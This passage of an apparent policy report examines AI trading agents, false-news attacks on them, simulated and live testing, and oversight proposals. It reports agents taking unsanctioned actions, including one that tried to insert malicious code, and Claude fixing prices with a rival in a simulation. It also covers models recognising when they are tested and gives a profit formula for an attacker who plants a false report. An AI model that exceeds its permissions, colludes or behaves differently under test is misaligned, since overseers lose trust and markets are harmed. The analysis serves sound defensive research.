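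The apparent reason for the sales may also affect their price impact. *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) derives a shift from a square-root towards a linear relationship between order size and price impact when orders are closely tied to information. Agents that all sell on a false report of an arrest might look like well-informed traders.

The next table shows how much anyone knows about each input.

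| Input | State of knowledge |
|---|---|
| Daily volume and volatility | Public, though both can change quickly in a panic |
| The constant Y | Known to within a factor of about three |
| Number of agents that read the same source | Unknown |
| Share of them that would react | Measured only in experiments, with widely varying results |
| Money each would trade | Unknown for real accounts |
| Time over which they would sell | Unknown |

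The figures of 200 agents and $250,000 are therefore only an illustration. In the "Fake News, Real Crashes" experiment, each agent traded about $16,000, so selling $50 million would take about 3,125 such agents. Wang and Saxena leave the number of agents on one feed as an unknown, N, because they found no published estimate of how many automated readers took part even in the 2013 crash.

### Noticing the attack and profiting from it

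A fall of 0.6% over a day is hard to detect in a share that often moves by 2%. An analyst using only daily prices would need about 40 such attacks to distinguish their average effect from chance. If the fall happened within a minute, it would be about six times the typical one-minute movement, and exchange surveillance should detect it immediately. Even then, only the agents' own logs would show that they had all read the same post.

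To profit, the attacker could sell borrowed shares worth q before posting the false report and buy them back after the fall. Let Q be the agents' total sales, V the daily volume and σ the daily volatility. If Y is 1 and each of her two trades costs her the full price move that the law gives for its size, then

profit = q × σ × (√Q − 2√q) ÷ √V

The profit is greatest when q is a ninth of Q. In the example, this is a position of about $5.6 million, which earns about $11,700. If only 20 agents react, her maximum profit is about $370. These figures leave out fees and ordinary price movements, which over ten minutes would typically add or subtract about $18,000 on the larger position. A 1.2% chance of a $1 million fine would cancel the average gain.

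On these assumptions the attack is hardly worth attempting, but that result depends heavily on the number of agents. When their sales rise from 0.1% to 10% of daily volume, the price fall becomes ten times as large and the attacker's best profit a thousand times as large. Not knowing how many agents share a source therefore affects predictions of whether anyone will try the attack much more than predictions of how far the price would fall. Profit may also be a poor guide to whether a hostile state would attack, since it might not care about making money.

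### Can simulated markets stand in for real ones?

Simulations could supply some of the missing numbers, because researchers can add as many agents as they like. Goldstein argues that a program can't distinguish the laboratory from the field. This holds for Q-learning tables, but a language model could detect a simulation from the many clues in its text, such as invented company names.

In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), twelve models judged whether transcripts came from tests (413 transcripts) or from real use (333). A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. Most of the transcripts were chats and coding sessions, so the scores could be higher or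 lower for trading.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in reasoning models' behaviour when their output mentioned being tested. However, Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out awareness of testing as a partial explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that another outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because its output so often mentioned being tested.

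The bias could go in either direction. A model may behave well because it suspects that somebody is checking, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that, in a simulated market for vending machines, Claude agreed with a rival to charge three dollars for bottled water and apparently indicated that it knew the market was simulated. It is hard to tell from this whether Claude would fix prices for real customers. Researchers could measure the bias by giving one agent the same prices and news twice, once with obvious signs of a simulation and once without, and comparing its orders.

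Simulated traders may also be poor substitutes for each other. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents moved towards the competitive price less reliably than markets of people. The agents' behaviour also varied with their model family and market role. The results of a simulation that fills every role with one model may therefore reflect that model's behaviour more than how markets work.

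Live tests avoid some of these problems because real prices and news keep arriving. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents in live markets for 30 days. The agents' returns often diverged from direct measurements of their abilities, so a month of good results is weak evidence that an agent is competent and even weaker evidence that it is safe. A live test with little or no money also can't show what happens when thousands of agents sell together, because its trades are too small to move the price.

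Researchers need a simulated order book for that, and its results depend on the price response they assume. In the data behind the TradeGauntlet simulator, the same imbalance between buy and sell orders had about 27 times as much effect on Microsoft's price as on Apple's after one second, measured in half-spreads. Nandi and colleagues also checked their price-response formula against the ABIDES simulator. For the largest false order, the formula fitted to Microsoft predicted a move of 0.24 half-spreads after one second, while ABIDES produced 0.09.

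The square-root law offers a partial check on a simulator, because a good one should reproduce it. But Bouchaud and colleagues note that a family of standard models reproduces the shape of the law while getting the effect of execution speed wrong. In these models, an order of the same size executed ten times faster moves the price 3.2 times as far, which does not match the data. A simulator can therefore reproduce the square-root shape and still mislead researchers about simultaneous selling.

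### Traders whose rules nobody can read

Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that people might be unable to predict what an AI trader will do next, even with a perfect record of what it has done. Economists usually assume that traders know different facts but describe the world in the same terms. One trader may expect interest rates to rise and another may expect them to fall, but each understands what the other expects. Brunnermeier instead considers "asymmetric understanding", in which AI traders can anticipate people but people cannot, even in principle, translate the AI's decision rule into their own concepts.

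Brunnermeier gives an example from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake. They later worked out why it was good. The worry is that people might never work out why AI traders make the decisions they do.

Test results are a weaker guide to the safety of an AI trader than to that of a drug, because an AI trader changes with every update, may notice that it is being tested, and can do more things than any tester could try. People can safely use many things they can't explain if the effects are reliable, as with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. But Brunnermeier argues that a drug stays the same after its trial, does not try to influence the result and acts in a limited number of ways.

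If this is right, a regulator's approval would lose value with every update. A person required to authorise large trades could be held liable for them without being able to judge the reasons behind them. Past behaviour would be a poor guide to behaviour under a new rule, because the agents might learn to exploit the rule, for instance by triggering a trading halt to shut out rivals. Brunnermeier therefore recommends simulated markets for exploring scenarios and stress testing, but not as a solution to understanding AI traders.

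Brunnermeier calls the policy analysis speculative and thinks the advantages of AI probably outweigh the risks. The economist Raghuram Rajan was more sceptical in the conference's *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, where he asked whether people are any easier to explain or to align with their employers' goals. Finance already copes with opaque people by requiring capital and collateral and by limiting the size of their positions.

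This is a strong reply when the danger is one firm's losses, because a clearing house can demand a deposit from a fund without knowing why the fund bought anything. But the clearing house usually bases the size of the deposit on past price movements, which would be less informative if many AI traders changed their behaviour at once.

Rajan asked whether such correlated behaviour might be the greatest danger, but also offered some evidence against it. Three chatbots asked to improve a nursery rhyme wrote three different verses. This is a weak test for markets because the same three models could describe an arrest in different words and still all decide to sell.

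Researchers could test at least part of Brunnermeier's claim by showing experienced traders an agent's past decisions and asking them to predict its next 500. The agent would then predict the traders' decisions in the same way. Brunnermeier's scenario would look more plausible if the agent predicted much better than the traders and the traders did not improve with practice. Brunnermeier calls for a measure of the gap in understanding but does not specify one.

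### Six open questions

| Question | What would answer it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents would act on the same message? | A register of the models and data in use | Financial regulators, with figures from brokers |
| How common is manipulation, and how much do detectors miss? | Order records labelled by investigators | Exchanges and regulators, with university researchers |
| How often do attacks and failures happen? | Shared reports of incidents and near misses | National regulators, in a common international format |
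| Do attacks work on systems in daily use? | Live red-team exercises, in which hired testers play the attacker | Trading firms and brokers, under a regulator's supervision |
| What if a model fails during a panic or a cyberattack? | A joint market and cyber stress test | Central banks, clearing houses and AI suppliers |
| Which defences work without blocking good trades? | Robustness benchmarks built from financial tasks | Universities and public AI institutes |

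The register should come first, because the number of agents that rely on one source is the largest gap in the example above and filling it requires no new science. The register would have to list more than model names, because *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test in share and cryptocurrency markets, found that an agent's design affected results more than its language model did. A useful entry would also include the agent's news sources and risk rules, how much money it controls and whether it can trade without approval. Brokers can count the accounts that agents run, but they may have to ask customers or software suppliers for the other details.

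Exchanges could then connect the register to actual trading. Detailed research access is possible, since Japan's exchange group gave Sato and Kanazawa the full history of every order, with codes that let them follow individual trading desks. If such data also recorded the type of algorithm, economists could repeat the German petrol-station study for shares. They could check whether spreads widen more in shares where two competing market makers both adopt learning programs than in shares where only one does.

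Labelled cases of manipulation are hard to produce. Prosecutions mostly cover crude spoofing, and a random sample would contain very little manipulation. If one trading session in 1,000 involved manipulation, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three cases and have a 5% chance of containing none. Investigators could instead review every session that a detector flags, plus a large random sample of the others, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Two investigators should judge each session independently, because their disagreements would show how uncertain the labels are. The data should include suspicious sessions that turned out to be innocent, since a detector must be trained to distinguish them from manipulation.

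Public incident lists are a poor substitute for proper reports. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry for Brunnermeier's conference speech, *Princeton Economist Warns of AI Risks to Financial Markets at Jackson Hole* (2026), although, according to the entry, no harm has occurred. Counting entries would therefore count a warning as an event. A useful report would record what the agent read, which model version it used, what it ordered, which control stopped it and how much money was lost. Reports should also cover near misses, because these are more common than losses and show which controls work. Regulators also need the total number of agents, since ten thefts a year would be alarming among 1,000 agents but much less so among 150,000.

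### Experiments on working systems

A red-team exercise would test the whole route from a post to an order, including how the post gets into the agent's news, a step that Wang and Saxena left out. Testers can't publish a false arrest report, since that could be market manipulation, but they could publish a true, trivial item with distinctive wording and see which systems pick it up. They could then put false reports into a firm's private copy of the news feed and send the resulting orders to a recorder instead of the exchange. Multiplying the success rates of the stages would give the missing estimate of how often the complete attack succeeds.

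Such exercises need many trials. Testers would need about 430 attempts against each of two defences to tell reliably that one fails 10% of the time and the other 5%. The exercises also need strong isolation, because agents can act outside the test environment. Brunnermeier recounts a report by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents with internet access took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

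Brunnermeier proposes a stress test in which a widely used model fails, an attacker compromises it or its supplier suddenly withdraws it. Banks and market infrastructure operators would have to show that they can switch to another model or an older version and keep critical functions running. A joint exercise could add false news and a clearing house that is restoring its records from backups. Central banks should run the exercise for all firms together, because separate plans may conflict. For example, if every bank switched to the same rival model, they would replace one shared weakness with another. The Bank of England's planned test of frontier AI and the agents in Project Logos could each supply part of the exercise.

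Benchmarks are cheaper, and the main difficulty is choosing what to score. Wang and Saxena propose comparing defences at a fixed rate of false alarms, to avoid rewarding agents that ignore the news. For example, if each defence could block 1% of genuine reports, the best would be the one that stopped the most false reports. Zeng and colleagues call for stress tests that follow a system through training, use and monitoring, which would show whether a defence still works after retraining. They also note that proprietary data make results hard to reproduce. Researchers could address this by sending their code to a secure computer at the exchange or bank and receiving only the results.

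### Secrecy and the danger of publishing attacks

Firms have good reasons not to disclose how their trading systems work. A competitor could copy a profitable strategy, and an attacker who knew a firm's model and news sources could rehearse attacks on a similar system. A public register would therefore create some of the risk it was meant to measure. Regulators could instead collect the details confidentially and publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of agent-controlled money that depends on the three largest models. The confidential register would still be a valuable target for hackers, so it should contain only what the estimates require.

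Publishing an attack can help both defenders and attackers. The 90-day wait customary for software flaws may achieve little for attacks on AI agents, because no patch can make an agent distinguish true news from false. A false report of an arrest takes no expertise to invent, so a paper showing that one fools agents helps careless owners more than criminals. An order schedule that evades a particular exchange's surveillance is much more useful to a manipulator. Researchers could publish their methods and success rates in both cases, but give a working schedule only to the exchange and its supervisors until they have changed the detector.

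Benchmarks need some secrecy because developers can train on published questions, and models may learn to recognise them as a test. The organisers could release sample questions but keep the scored ones private and regularly replace them with questions based on new events. Outsiders would then have to trust the organisers' scores, so a second institution should be able to inspect the hidden questions and repeat the test.
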